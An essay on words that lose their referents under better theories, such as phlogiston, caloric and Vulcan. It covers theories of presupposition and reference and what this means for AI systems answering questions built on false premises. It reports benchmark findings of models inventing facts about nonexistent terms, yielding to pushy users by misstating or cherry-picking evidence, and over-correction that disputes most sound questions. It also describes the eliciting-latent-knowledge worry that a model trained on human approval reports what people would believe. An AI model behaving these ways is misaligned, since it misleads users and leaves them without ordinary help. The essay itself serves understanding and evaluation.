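# When human concepts fail to refer under a better scientific theory

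## What does it mean for a better theory to leave a word without a referent?

A word's *referent* is the thing, kind or quantity in the world that the word stands for. The referent of "Paris" is a city, and the referent of "gold" is a metal. A general word such as "whale" also has an *extension*, which is everything the word applies to, in this case every whale. Speakers rarely have to think about what their words refer to, because they share a view of the world and their words fit it well enough. But when someone finds a better theory, a word that careful people have used for decades in experiments and arguments can turn out to stand for nothing, or for two things that nobody had told apart. It is then no longer obvious what to do with the questions people were using the word to ask.

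The *ontology* of a theory or model is the set of things, kinds and quantities that exist according to it. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who described an ontology as an attempt to answer the question "What is the world really made of?" and thought it the part of science most subject to radical change. People can see some of the things in an ontology. The rest are *theoretical posits*, unobserved things that a theory includes to explain what people do observe. Atoms began as posits. Scientists used them to explain chemical bonds and the jittering of tiny grains in water when no one could yet show that atoms existed, and the chemist Marcelin Berthelot objected to the whole idea. Words for posits are especially at risk of having no referent, because they come into general use before anyone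 has established that the things they are meant to name exist.

A better theory may keep an old posit under a new description or drop it altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* illustrates the difference with light and demons, following a distinction Steven Savitt drew in 1974. Physicists who came to understand light as electromagnetic radiation gave up many earlier beliefs about it, but no one concluded that light does not exist. By contrast, doctors who explain strange behaviour by schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome have nothing in their theories that they could sensibly identify with a malevolent spirit, so they say that there are no demons and never were.

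"Demon" is a case of *reference failure*, in which a word in use refers to nothing, or to no one thing determinately. Some words fail in the second way because they have too many candidate referents.

### Five questions and four outcomes

Five questions illustrate the range of cases. In each, an *asker* asks something in their own concepts, and an *answerer* (a person or a system) has to reply using a better theory.

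- "How much phlogiston is in a pound of charcoal?"
- "How much caloric flows from the hot body to the cold one?"
- "What is the mass of this fast particle?"
- "How many species of giraffe are there?"
- "Does she believe the shop is open?"

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Modern chemists say that burning charcoal takes up oxygen from the air and that phlogiston doesn't exist. "Phlogiston" is the textbook example of a word without a referent, although James Ladyman argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) that some central terms of phlogiston theory can be regarded as referring.

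Many physicists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, but they dropped this idea when they came to understand heat as the motion of molecules. The word "heat" still refers to something, and physicists today can say how much heat flows from a hot body to a cold one. "Caloric" has no referent because the false fluid theory is part of the word's meaning.

Newtonian physicists used the word "mass" for one quantity, but in relativity it could refer to either of two. Rest mass is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass grows as a body speeds up and reaches twice the rest mass at about 87 per cent of the speed of light. The two are nearly equal at everyday speeds, so nobody before Einstein had a reason to choose between them, but they differ substantially for a fast particle.

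The question of how many giraffe species there are has a different defect, since nobody doubts that giraffes exist or disputes which animals they are. In *A comparative approach for species delimitation*, Petzold and Hassanin (2020) applied a range of current methods to the available DNA sequences and got results from two species to six, with the best support for three. The giraffe specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) now recognize four, according to the IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*.

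Disagreement of this kind does not by itself show that "species" has failed to refer, because biologists may simply have more work to do. Bercovitch, Berry and colleagues (2017), in *How many species of giraffe are there?*, traced the rival counts to different datasets, statistical techniques and criteria for naming. More data and better statistics could remove the first two sources of disagreement, but they might not remove the third, because biologists who agreed on every fact about giraffe genes and mating could still draw the line between species in different places. To that extent, "species" covers several rival classifications, and asking for *the* number of giraffe species assumes that one of them is privileged.

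Some words still refer even though people held false beliefs about the things they named. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and chemists long supposed that atoms had no parts. Physicists later found that atoms do have parts, but kept using the word for the same things. Similarly, people who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales.

In each of these cases an old theory proved false, as phlogiston theory did, but a theory can be false even though its central word refers. The philosopher Timothy Lyons's list of false theories that led to impressive predictions, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory change, includes Dalton's atomic theory as well as the phlogiston and caloric theories. All three were wrong in important ways, but chemists still use "atom" for something that exists, while "phlogiston" and "caloric" turned out not to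 refer to anything.

A person can be wrong *about* something only if their word refers to it. A sailor who says that whales are fish has made a mistake about certain animals, because his word "whale" picks those animals out. His other claims about whales can still be true, such as a report of three whales off the bow. A biologist can also correct him using his own word, by saying "whales are mammals". On the standard view, a chemist can't correct a believer in phlogiston this way, because no true sentence begins "phlogiston is really" and goes on to name a substance. Saul Kripke holds in *Naming and Necessity* (1972) that the biologist need not even have a different concept of fish from the layman, but "simply corrects the layman".

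Kripke extends the point with a stranger case, based on an example from Hilary Putnam, in which cats turn out to be demons planted by a magician. He thinks people would then be inclined to say that cats are not animals after all, rather than that there are no cats. So a word can keep its referent despite an enormous error. But suppose scientists announce a new kind of thing, and later find that their samples belong to a known kind and looked different only because of an observational error. Kripke thinks we would surely say that the new kind does not exist, even though this error was smaller and the samples were real and all alike. He also allows that if the stuff people call gold turned out to be a mix of different substances, speakers might say that there are two kinds of gold, or they might drop the word.

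The number of false beliefs people associate with a word is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a referent. Theories of reference disagree about what does decide this.

A word can refer to something even if scientists have no use for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism gives the example of weeds. Botanists don't use the category because it depends on which plants gardeners dislike and doesn't match botanical kinds. But weeds still exist, and a botanist can tell a gardener how many are in the flower bed.

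Belief is hard to classify because we don't have the better theory yet. Paul Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), called common-sense psychology "a radically false theory" and expected a completed neuroscience to displace its ontology, including beliefs. If he is right, "belief" has no referent, like "demon". But it might instead turn out like "light", which refers to something real whose nature surprised us, or like "weed".

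In a 1960 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, W. V. O. Quine asked whether a physicalist, who holds that everything is physical, repudiates pain in favour of a bodily state or identifies pain with that state. He suggested that the distinction is unreal. He may be right if the aim is only to list what exists, since the bodily states are on the list either way. But his suggestion is much less plausible when someone wants an answer to a question. A patient told that pain is a state of the nervous system will draw quite different conclusions from one told that there is no such thing as pain.

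### A modern chemist answers a question from 1780

Phlogiston was still a serious scientific subject in 1780. Joseph Priestley was sending the Royal Society new work on it three years later, including *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783). Historians have usually described a rather sudden and nearly unanimous switch to Antoine Lavoisier's rival chemistry late in the century, but Hasok Chang questions this account in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*.

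Even asking how much phlogiston weighed was reasonable, because the term was accepted and there was experimental evidence that the substance had weight. *Phlogiston*, an early *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, reports that nobody had ever obtained it by itself, but gives as evidence of its weight that steel was always heavier than the iron used to make it. The extra weight in fact came from carbon that the iron had taken up.

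Now put a modern chemist in front of this asker, and simplify the question: does charcoal contain more phlogiston than ash?

Suppose someone asks whether charcoal contains more phlogiston than ash. A competent chemist of the time would have said "yes", which correctly tells the asker which of the two to burn as fuel. It also confirms the false belief that charcoal contains a substance that can be extracted and weighed, and the asker may spend years trying to extract it. "No" is strictly true on one reading, since neither charcoal nor ash contains any phlogiston. But the asker will take it to mean that charcoal has no more of what makes things burn than ash has, which is a worse error than believing that phlogiston exists.

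The remaining option is to decline to answer because the question makes a false assumption. A chemist who declines without explanation hasn't lied, but the asker will naturally guess that the chemist doesn't know or that nobody has measured it yet, and either guess allows the asker to go on believing in phlogiston. The chemist has also withheld facts the asker could have used, such as that a pound of charcoal, if it were pure carbon, would combine with about two and two-thirds pounds of oxygen when it burned completely.

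The same three replies also mislead in other cases on the list, though in different ways. Suppose Churchland is right about belief, and someone asks whether a friend believes the shop is open. Answering "no", meaning that there are no beliefs, would lead the asker to think the friend expects the shop to be shut. In the giraffe case, answering only "four" is misleading because it hides the choice of criteria that produced that number.

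An AI system that understood the world much better than its users might be to them roughly what this chemist is to the asker of 1780. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, addresses the related problem of how to get an AI to tell people what it knows when its model is built from different concepts than theirs. Such a difference between an AI's concepts and its users' is an *ontology mismatch*.

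In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI guards a diamond. The human owner thinks in terms of a few places where the diamond might be, such as the vault, a robber's pack or another country, while the AI tracks what is at each point in space. Translation is easy because one can look up the diamond's coordinates and see which of the owner's places they fall in. Christiano and colleagues deliberately kept to facts that are not "philosophically fraught", and "diamond" has a referent in both models. There would be no such rule for translation if the owner asked about something that had no counterpart in the AI's model, or had two.

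They also describe how training can go wrong even on the easy questions. People reward answers that look right to them, so the AI may learn to report what a person would believe after seeing the evidence, rather than what is true. If chemists in 1780 had trained such an AI and asked it how much phlogiston a substance contained, it would have given them a number.

The comparison makes the AI's situation look easier than it is in at least one respect. A modern chemist can use two centuries of textbooks and historical scholarship to find out what "phlogiston" meant to the people who used the word, what they did with it in the laboratory, and which of their claims still hold under another name. A system whose concepts were more advanced than those of any human science would have no such literature, and its users could not check a translation by reading about the new theory. Like the asker, they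 also would not know which of their own words had failed to refer.

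## What is the true answer to a question about something that does not exist?

Part of the modern chemist's trouble is that the word "phlogiston" refers to nothing, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1890s about whether a statement containing such a word is false or is neither true nor false. The dispute matters for questions too, because someone who asks one wants a true statement in reply.

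### Kepler and the king of France

Gottlob Frege, the German logician, raised the problem in his 1892 essay "On Sense and Reference". He argued that someone who says "Kepler died in misery" takes for granted that the name "Kepler" designates someone, but does not assert it. If the speaker did assert it, a person who disagreed would have to say "Either Kepler did not die in misery, or the name 'Kepler' designates nothing." Instead they just say "Kepler did not die in misery", which takes the same thing for granted, so it is a *presupposition* of both statements. Frege held that when a name designates nothing, a sentence using it still has a meaning but is neither true nor false. He thought this was a defect of ordinary language, and proposed to fix it in a scientific language by giving every empty term a referent by convention.

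Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, called that cure "plainly artificial" and thought the diagnosis was wrong too. In 1905 "the King of England is bald" was a statement about a particular man. By the same reasoning "the King of France is bald" should be about whoever "the King of France" denotes, and since France was a republic, it denoted nobody. The sentence ought then to be nonsense. But Russell thought it was obviously not nonsense, because it was false. He concluded that the phrase "the King of France" does not stand for anything in the first place, even when there is a king, and that the grammar of the sentence hides what it means. On his analysis it makes three claims:

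- At least one person is king of France.
- At most one person is king of France.
- Whoever is king of France is bald.

In logical notation, "The king of France is bald" is ∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx), where K means "is king of France" and B means "is bald". Nothing in the formula has to refer to a king. If France has no king, the claim that someone is king of France is false, so the whole formula is false.

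The analysis also solves a puzzle about negation. By the law of excluded middle, either "the King of France is bald" or "the King of France is not bald" must be true. Yet he is not on the list of bald things, and he is not on the list of things that aren't bald either. (Russell remarked that Hegelians, "who love a synthesis", would probably conclude that he wears a wig.) The way out is that "the King of France is not bald" has two readings:

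- There is exactly one king of France, and he is not bald: ∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ ¬Bx).
- It is not the case that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald: ¬∃x(Kx ∧ ∀y(Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx).

There are two ways to deny the sentence "The king of France is bald." The narrow denial is that France has a king who is not bald, which is false because France has no king. The wide denial is that it is not the case that France has a king who is bald, which is true for the same reason. Only the wide denial contradicts the original sentence, so the law of excluded middle still holds.

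This was the standard treatment for almost half a century. Then Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, attacked it by distinguishing a sentence from its use. Under Louis XIV, a courtier could use "The king of France is wise" to say something true or false about Louis. Someone who says it today uses the same meaningful sentence but refers to no one, and so says nothing true or false. Strawson thought a listener would be puzzled and say that France has no king, rather than reply "that's false".

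Cohen (2008) states the difference between Russell's and Strawson's theories in terms of entailment. One statement *entails* another if it cannot be true unless the other is true. On Russell's theory, "The king of France is bald" entails that there is a king, so it is false if there is no king. On Strawson's theory, it presupposes that there is a king, so without one it is neither true nor false.

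Tensmeyer (2012), in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, recounts that Russell was unimpressed by Strawson's view and regarded the disagreement as verbal. Russell preferred to use "false" so that every meaningful sentence is either true or false. He would have a good case if the aim were only to settle how to use that word, but the two views also differ on whether "no" is a proper answer to "Is the king of France bald?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, Strawson was not offering a complete rival theory but picking out uses of "the" that Russell's theory did not fit, and he defended that central claim for the rest of his life.

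### How to find a presupposition

Frege's remark about Kepler contains a test that linguists still use. They negate a sentence or turn it into a question, and check which assumptions remain. "The king of France is bald", "The king of France is not bald" and "Is the king of France bald?" all suggest that France has a king. Ordinary entailments do not survive these changes. "She bought a spaniel" entails that she bought a dog, but "She didn't buy a spaniel" and "Did she buy a spaniel?" leave open whether she bought a dog.

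The test favours Strawson, though not decisively. Russell can say that people usually hear the narrow denial, which does entail that there is a king. Sentences like "The king of France is not bald, because there is no king of France" are odd but make sense, and Russell can explain them more easily because they express the wide denial. Defenders of Strawson usually reply that such a speaker is objecting to what someone else has said, not making an ordinary denial.

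A clause can also presuppose something that the longer sentence containing it does not. Russell takes an example from *The Tempest*, in which the King might say "If Ferdinand is not drowned, Ferdinand is my only son." The phrase "my only son" would normally presuppose a living son, but here the if-clause supplies that assumption, and the sentence could be true even if Ferdinand had drowned.

Later work made the verdicts look less stable. In 1964 Strawson returned to the subject with the example "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France," which he agreed most people would call false. He suggested that the verdict depends on the sentence's topic, meaning what it is about in its context. A sentence about the exhibition, which exists, says something untrue about it, whereas a sentence about the king of France has nothing to be true or false of.

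In 2004, the linguist Kai von Fintel offered a different explanation, using an example from Peter Lasersohn. If someone points at an empty chair and says that the king of France is sitting in it, people readily call the statement false. Von Fintel argued that they can reject it without considering whether France has a king, because the chair is empty either way. With "The king of France is bald," they have nothing else to check. He concluded that people's willingness to call a sentence false is a poor guide to whether it has a presupposition. He recommended asking instead whether a listener could object, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that France had a king."

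These are philosophers' and linguists' judgements about a handful of examples, so they are fairly weak evidence of how people in general react. But the same pattern appears with phlogiston. "A pound of charcoal contains two ounces of phlogiston" is about charcoal, which exists, so a chemist who knows everything in it can call the sentence false. "Phlogiston is lighter than air" isn't about anything a chemist could examine, and calling it false seems to suggest that phlogiston is heavier.

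### Working out the charcoal question

So far we have discussed statements, but our asker of 1780 has asked a question. In 1958 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that knowing what a question means is the same as knowing what would count as an answer to it. He later treated a question formally as the set of its possible answers, so "Is it raining?" is the set containing "it is raining" and "it is not raining". The logician Nuel Belnap used this idea to say that a question presupposes whatever has to be true for at least one of its answers to be true. "Has he stopped smoking?" has two possible answers, "he used to smoke and has stopped" and "he used to smoke and still does". Neither can be true of a man who never smoked, so the question presupposes that he once did. "He never smoked" is a *corrective answer*, which denies the presupposition instead of giving one of the possible answers.

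The possible answers to "How much phlogiston is in a pound of charcoal?" have the form "a pound of charcoal contains exactly *n* ounces of phlogiston", where *n* can be any number from zero to sixteen.

Russell's method needs a description to put in place of the word. He treated the name "Apollo" this way, replacing it by what a classical dictionary gives, such as "the sun-god". For "phlogiston" we might use "the substance in all combustible bodies that makes them burn and leaves them as they burn". (Someone could dispute this description, and whether descriptions fix what such words refer to is a separate question.) The answer for *n* ounces becomes:

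"There is exactly one substance in all combustible bodies that makes them burn and escapes as they burn, and a pound of charcoal contains *n* ounces of it."

On Russell's account, every answer on the list is false, including "none" when it means zero ounces, because each claims that there is such a substance. But "none" is true when it means the wide denial, which rejects the whole list: it is not the case that there is such a substance and that charcoal contains some of it.

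For Strawson, someone who says "The phlogiston in this charcoal weighs two ounces" has tried to refer to something and failed. No amount would be a true or false answer to how much phlogiston the charcoal contains. The question does not arise, and anyone who is asked it has to correct it.

But people don't always use a noun to refer to something. "There are no unicorns in the garden" is plainly true. The speaker means that nothing in the garden is a unicorn, not that some particular unicorns are elsewhere. "There is no phlogiston in charcoal" can likewise mean that nothing in charcoal is phlogiston, and a follower of Strawson could accept that as true. I think this removes most of the disagreement about "none", because both sides can find a reading on which it is true without having to say that it is the kind of answer the asker wanted.

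Corrective answers such as "Phlogiston does not exist" raise another puzzle. The sentence looks like a statement about phlogiston, but if it is true, there is no phlogiston for it to be about. Russell's analysis resolves this easily, since the sentence just means that no substance fits the description. On Strawson's approach, the word "phlogiston" must have some function other than referring. An answerer can avoid the puzzle by replacing the word with its description, as in "No single substance leaves all bodies when they burn."

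Russell's two readings also explain how a question about something that does not exist can be a real question. "George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*" can mean that exactly one man wrote the novel and the king wondered whether that man was Scott. More naturally, it means that the king wondered whether exactly one man wrote it and that man was Scott. "The asker wants to know how much phlogiston charcoal contains" is false on the first kind of reading, since there is no phlogiston for him to wonder about, but true on the second. An answerer can therefore describe the asker's curiosity accurately without believing in phlogiston.

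A true "none" would mislead him because he will naturally hear it as he would hear the answer to "How much gold is in a pound of charcoal?" There, "none" tells him that charcoal lacks a substance which other things contain. If he hears "none" about phlogiston in the same way, he will falsely conclude that phlogiston exists and charcoal has none of it. The philosopher Paul Grice described the reasoning behind such inferences. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives them the information they need, so they would expect someone who knew that phlogiston didn't exist to say so. An answerer who says only "none" therefore seems to accept that there is some elsewhere.

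If the asker went on to ask about sulphur, oil, iron and ash, and got "none" each time, he might begin to suspect that the problem lay with the word and not the substances. A corrective answer gives him that clue at once, whereas a single "none" does not. How much else the answerer should add is a question of policy, which logic does not settle.

### What language models do with such questions

Researchers have tested whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give corrective answers when they should. Two early benchmarks used real people's questions. CREPE (2023) took them from a Reddit forum where people request simple explanations, and about a quarter of its questions contained a false presupposition. (QA)² (2023) used search-engine queries. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) reproduce examples in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, including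 a question about how physicists "catch" subatomic particles for use in an accelerator and a query about where in Southampton the *Titanic* was built (it was built in Belfast).

The closest thing to a test on phlogiston is *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a benchmark of words that refer to nothing. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real terms and names to make 62,411 new ones, such as "pericline circuit" and "hemophilia lymphoma", and kept only those with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models either whether the thing existed or a question that assumed it did, such as what it meant or where it was discovered. Any reply that did not abstain counted as a failure.

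Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 6 per cent of a sample of invented terms when asked whether they existed, and on 42 per cent when asked what they meant. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, set to reason only briefly, failed 4 per cent of the time on questions about existence and 73 per cent of the time on questions about place. So a model can often tell that a term is empty when asked directly, but still make up facts about it when the question presupposes that the term refers to something. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the larger of two Llama models failed on meaning about twice as often as the smaller.

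Jung and Gonen also looked at common real terms and found that the models best at abstaining on invented terms tended to abstain more on real ones too. Some of these models' success may therefore have come from a general tendency to abstain.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, May 2026) tests whether reasoning at length before answering helps models notice a false premise. The study used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, each already rated true, false or mixed, and put every claim to the models in five ways. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile, the neutral version asks whether this is so. In the second version, the user mentions having heard it. The third calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence, the fourth asks for an article confirming it, and the fifth demands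 a report. The models, all from 2025, were GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, each tested with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral, and its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, averaged over the five versions, and 37 to 70 per cent in the most forceful version. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning rejected 84 per cent of false claims when the question was neutral and 59 per cent of the same claims when the user demanded a report, which shows that ignorance was not the main problem. Its accuracy on true claims rose from 80 to 91 per cent over the same range because it was agreeing more with true and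 false claims alike.

The most forceful version is a weak test of presupposition by itself, because it demands a report confirming the claim and the model may just be following that instruction. But accuracy on false claims had already fallen to 76 per cent when the user only called the claim widely accepted and asked for evidence. In a sample of 240 failures by two of the models, Sathyanathan and colleagues found that the reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57 per cent of cases, and that in 43 per cent the model chose to present supporting facts selectively, leave out contrary ones or misstate them.

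The results on mixed claims deserve more attention. The right reply to these claims was neither to agree nor to disagree, so they are a little like the question of how many giraffe species there are. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning gave a neutral reply to only 4 per cent of them. Switching reasoning on cut the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 19 per cent to 5. More reasoning made these models more decisive, which is a fault when a question has no single straightforward answer.

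### The cost of correcting too much

The obvious remedy is to make models look for false presuppositions. In an August 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined how this affects answers to questions that have none. They took four benchmarks that contain both kinds of question, including CREPE and (QA)², and compared plain answering with methods for catching false presuppositions. Some methods used instructions to look for errors, others had the model list the question's presuppositions and check each one, and a few retrained or altered the model itself. A judge model marked each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a clear and correct explanation of the error if the question had a false presupposition, or a normal answer with no needless doubt if it didn't.

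Methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions almost always did worse on ordinary questions. The contrast was greatest on Cancer-Myth, a set of patients' questions that a language model wrote and physicians checked. The table shows the share of Gemini 3 Flash's replies that received full marks when the model had no outside documents to consult.

| Method | False presupposition | Ordinary question |
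|---|---|---|
| Answer the question directly | 29% | 100% |
| First decide whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% |
| Instructions tuned on false-presupposition questions only | 97% | 21% |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% |

How bad this is depends on how often people ask questions with false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and put the figure at about 13 per cent, but the sample is small, so the estimate is rough. At that rate, direct answering averages about 4.6 out of 5 in the case shown in the table, and the instructions tuned only on false presuppositions average about 2.9. Those instructions would score higher than direct answering only if nearly half of all questions had a false presupposition.

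That calculation treats both errors as equally harmful, which seems wrong for medicine. A patient who gets an unnecessary caveat loses a little time, while one whose mistaken belief about a treatment goes uncorrected may act on it. According to the paper, false presuppositions may also be more common among patients than among chatbot users in general. Still, if a system disputed three-quarters of sound questions, people would soon learn to ignore its corrections.

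The trade-off is not inevitable either. Tuning on both kinds of question did about as well overall as direct answering, and caught many more errors. On (QA)², when Gemini 3 Flash had the relevant documents, one method of listing and checking assumptions raised the share of answers with full marks from 85 to 92 per cent on questions with false presuppositions, and lowered it only from 99 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions about images, which made its judgements slightly more reliable both when it called a premise false and when it accepted one.

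More worryingly, the suspicious methods may succeed by rejecting true presuppositions along with false ones. Wang and colleagues wrote out the presuppositions of the cancer questions and asked models to mark each one true or false. Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false ones, but it also rejected 78 of 116 true ones. A checker that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every falsehood without distinguishing falsehoods from truths. A nineteenth-century chemist who refused to believe in any unobserved entity would have been right about phlogiston but, like Berthelot, wrong about atoms.

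All of this evidence comes from tests that required someone to know the right answers beforehand, a limit that better scores would not remove. Physicians checked the cancer myths, Wikipedia was the reference for many of the claims in the May study, and the invented terms counted as nonexistent because no document mentioned them. If chemists had built such a benchmark in 1780, they would have classed the charcoal question as an ordinary one. Their libraries contained many documents about phlogiston, so the word would have passed Jung and Gonen's test for existence. A model that replied that there was no such substance would have received a 1, the mark that Wang and colleagues give when a model wrongly rejects a question as having a false presupposition.

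## What fixes the reference of the words in a question?

Russell's method made the charcoal question answerable by replacing the word "phlogiston" with a description. This assumes that the description determines what the word refers to. Many philosophers think it doesn't, and a different account of how words get their referents can lead to a different answer.

Neptune and Vulcan make a simpler test case than phlogiston. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune within a degree of the position he predicted. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and again suggested undiscovered matter, this time close to the Sun. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. In 1915 Einstein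 explained the extra motion by the curvature of spacetime near the Sun. Suppose someone in 1860 asks how heavy Vulcan is.

### Descriptions fail too often

According to the *description theory*, a word refers to whatever fits the description that competent speakers associate with it. Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, gives "Vulcan" as an example the theory explains well. No planet fits the description "the planet in orbit between Mercury and the Sun", so "Vulcan" refers to nothing.

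The description theory does worse with things that exist but people describe wrongly. Almost everyone who has heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano knows him as the discoverer of Peano's axioms, but Richard Dedekind discovered them. If that description determined whom the name refers to, people who say "Peano" would be talking about Dedekind. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, discuss Kripke's example of Jonah. Biblical scholars generally think Jonah was a real man, although they reject nearly everything the Bible says about him. The description theory implies that Jonah did not exist if the story is false.

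John Searle and P. F. Strawson loosened the theory so that a name refers to whatever fits *most* of the descriptions people attach to it. On this version "Jonah" still fails to refer, because most of the descriptions attached to it are false. The change isn't much help with scientific words either, because their descriptions come from theories, and theories change. If an atom has to be an indivisible particle, there are no atoms. We can trim the description until something fits, but Rivat (2025) points out in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* that a very short description may fit several radically different things.

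### Causes succeed too easily

Kripke and Putnam proposed the *causal theory* instead. Someone introduces a word for a thing they have encountered, and other people pick it up, intending to use it the same way, and pass it on. A speaker today refers to Jonah because a chain of these borrowings leads back to him. Devitt regards the borrowing as the most original part of the theory, because it lets people refer to a thing even if they know very little about it or are wrong about it. On this theory, the cats in Kripke's example could turn out to be demons and still be cats.

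On this version of the theory, a scientist can name an unobserved thing by pointing at its effects and saying "whatever is causing that". Rivat observes that this makes reference too easy, because there is presumably always some cause. "Vulcan" would refer to the curvature of spacetime, and an astronomer would have to tell someone asking about Vulcan in 1860 that it exists but is not a planet. "Demon" would refer to whatever disorders made people seem possessed.

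Kripke's own view was less extreme. He allowed that a description could fix a name's referent when the name is introduced. His example was "Neptune", introduced as the name of the planet that caused certain irregularities in other planets' orbits. On this account, "Vulcan" fails to refer because no planet fits its description. But the earlier difficulty then returns when the name is introduced, because we have to decide which parts of the description must be true for the name to refer.

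### Water and arthritis

Putnam had a further argument against description theories. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, Oscar on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth would have associated the same descriptions with "water". Putnam held that Oscar's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If Oscar had asked whether a glass of XYZ was water, the true answer would have been "no", even though nobody at the time could have explained why.

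This is *semantic externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the world and on other speakers, not only on what the speaker has in mind. Putnam's argument depends on the word "water" referring to a kind whose boundary chemists can discover. *Water is not H2O* points out that externalists therefore assume that the kinds recognized in ordinary language match scientific kinds.

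Other speakers also help fix what a person's words refer to, through what Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could. *Deference* is using a word with the intention that it mean what the experts or the community mean by it.

Tyler Burge extended the argument in 1979 with the example of a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. The patient tells a doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh, but accepts the correction when the doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and the same private thoughts up to that visit, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. In that community, his claim would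 have been true. So the correct answer to "Do I have arthritis in my thigh?" depends on how other people use the word.

The first patient takes himself to have been wrong about arthritis, which makes sense only if his word already meant what the doctor's did. Someone could say that he meant his own wider category and only changed his usage afterwards, but he doesn't defend himself that way.

### How far deference reaches

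The patient defers to a doctor in the same room, but it is less clear whether anyone can defer to experts who have not been born.

Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) describes an isolated tribe of Druids who have never seen an aeroplane. When they see a bomber crash on their island, they exclaim that a great silver bird has fallen from the sky, and from then on they count planes as birds. But if the bomber had crashed unseen and they had found it months later with the crew camping in it, they would have called it a silver house and would not have counted planes as birds. In both cases the Druids think they are using "bird" just as they always have. The order of events settles how they extend the word, and nothing in their earlier usage favoured either outcome.

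Jackman (1999) adapts the case in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. His Druids have a word, "ave", and their beliefs about aves fit birds and flying things equally well. Suppose a Druid asks whether all aves are alive, and dies before any plane arrives. According to Jackman, the true answer depends on where the other Druids first see a plane. If they first see one on the ground, "ave" meant "bird" all along and the answer is yes. If they first see one in the air, it meant "flying thing" all along and the answer is no.

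Jackman argues that this dependence on the future is not causal, so it does not let the future change the past. Whether a bet placed on Monday is the losing bet depends on Saturday's race, but the race doesn't change what happened on Monday. He also holds that later speakers can choose a reading only if it preserves enough of the community's settled beliefs and uses and no rival reading preserves many more. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, he adds that changes count only when people make them because they have learned something, not for convenience.

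Jackman admits that many people find it hard to believe that what someone meant could depend on events after their death. They can say instead that it was indeterminate whether "ave" applied to planes until the Druids met one. That seems the safer view for an answerer, who can't look up future usage and can tell the Druid that the meaning of his word doesn't settle the question.

People could come to defer to a machine, as they now defer to doctors and dictionaries, if they regularly let it settle doubtful cases. Its knowledge of the world would not be enough by itself. A visitor from another planet might understand human joints perfectly and still have no authority over the word "arthritis", because that authority comes from a community's practice of using the word. Wilson's case also suggests a risk that, where past usage leaves two extensions open, a trusted machine's first ruling might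 become correct just because everyone followed it, and the asker would mistake the ruling for a discovery.

### Psillos's three conditions

Stathis Psillos, a philosopher of science, tried to combine the two theories so that reference would be neither too hard nor too easy. As Rivat reconstructs his account, a term in a theory refers to an entity if it meets three conditions:

- **Causal link.** Scientists introduced the term, or use it, to pick out the cause of certain observed phenomena, and the entity is that cause.
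- **Satisfaction.** The entity fits the core description that the theory uses to explain those phenomena.
- **Tracking.** The core description captures the properties that make the entity the kind of thing it is and that the theory cannot do without in its explanation.

The curvature of spacetime meets the causal condition for "Vulcan", but it doesn't fit the core description, a body whose gravity pulls on Mercury. The right answer to someone who asked about Vulcan in 1860 is therefore to correct the assumption that it exists. Neptune, by contrast, meets all three conditions for the planet that Le Verrier predicted in 1846.

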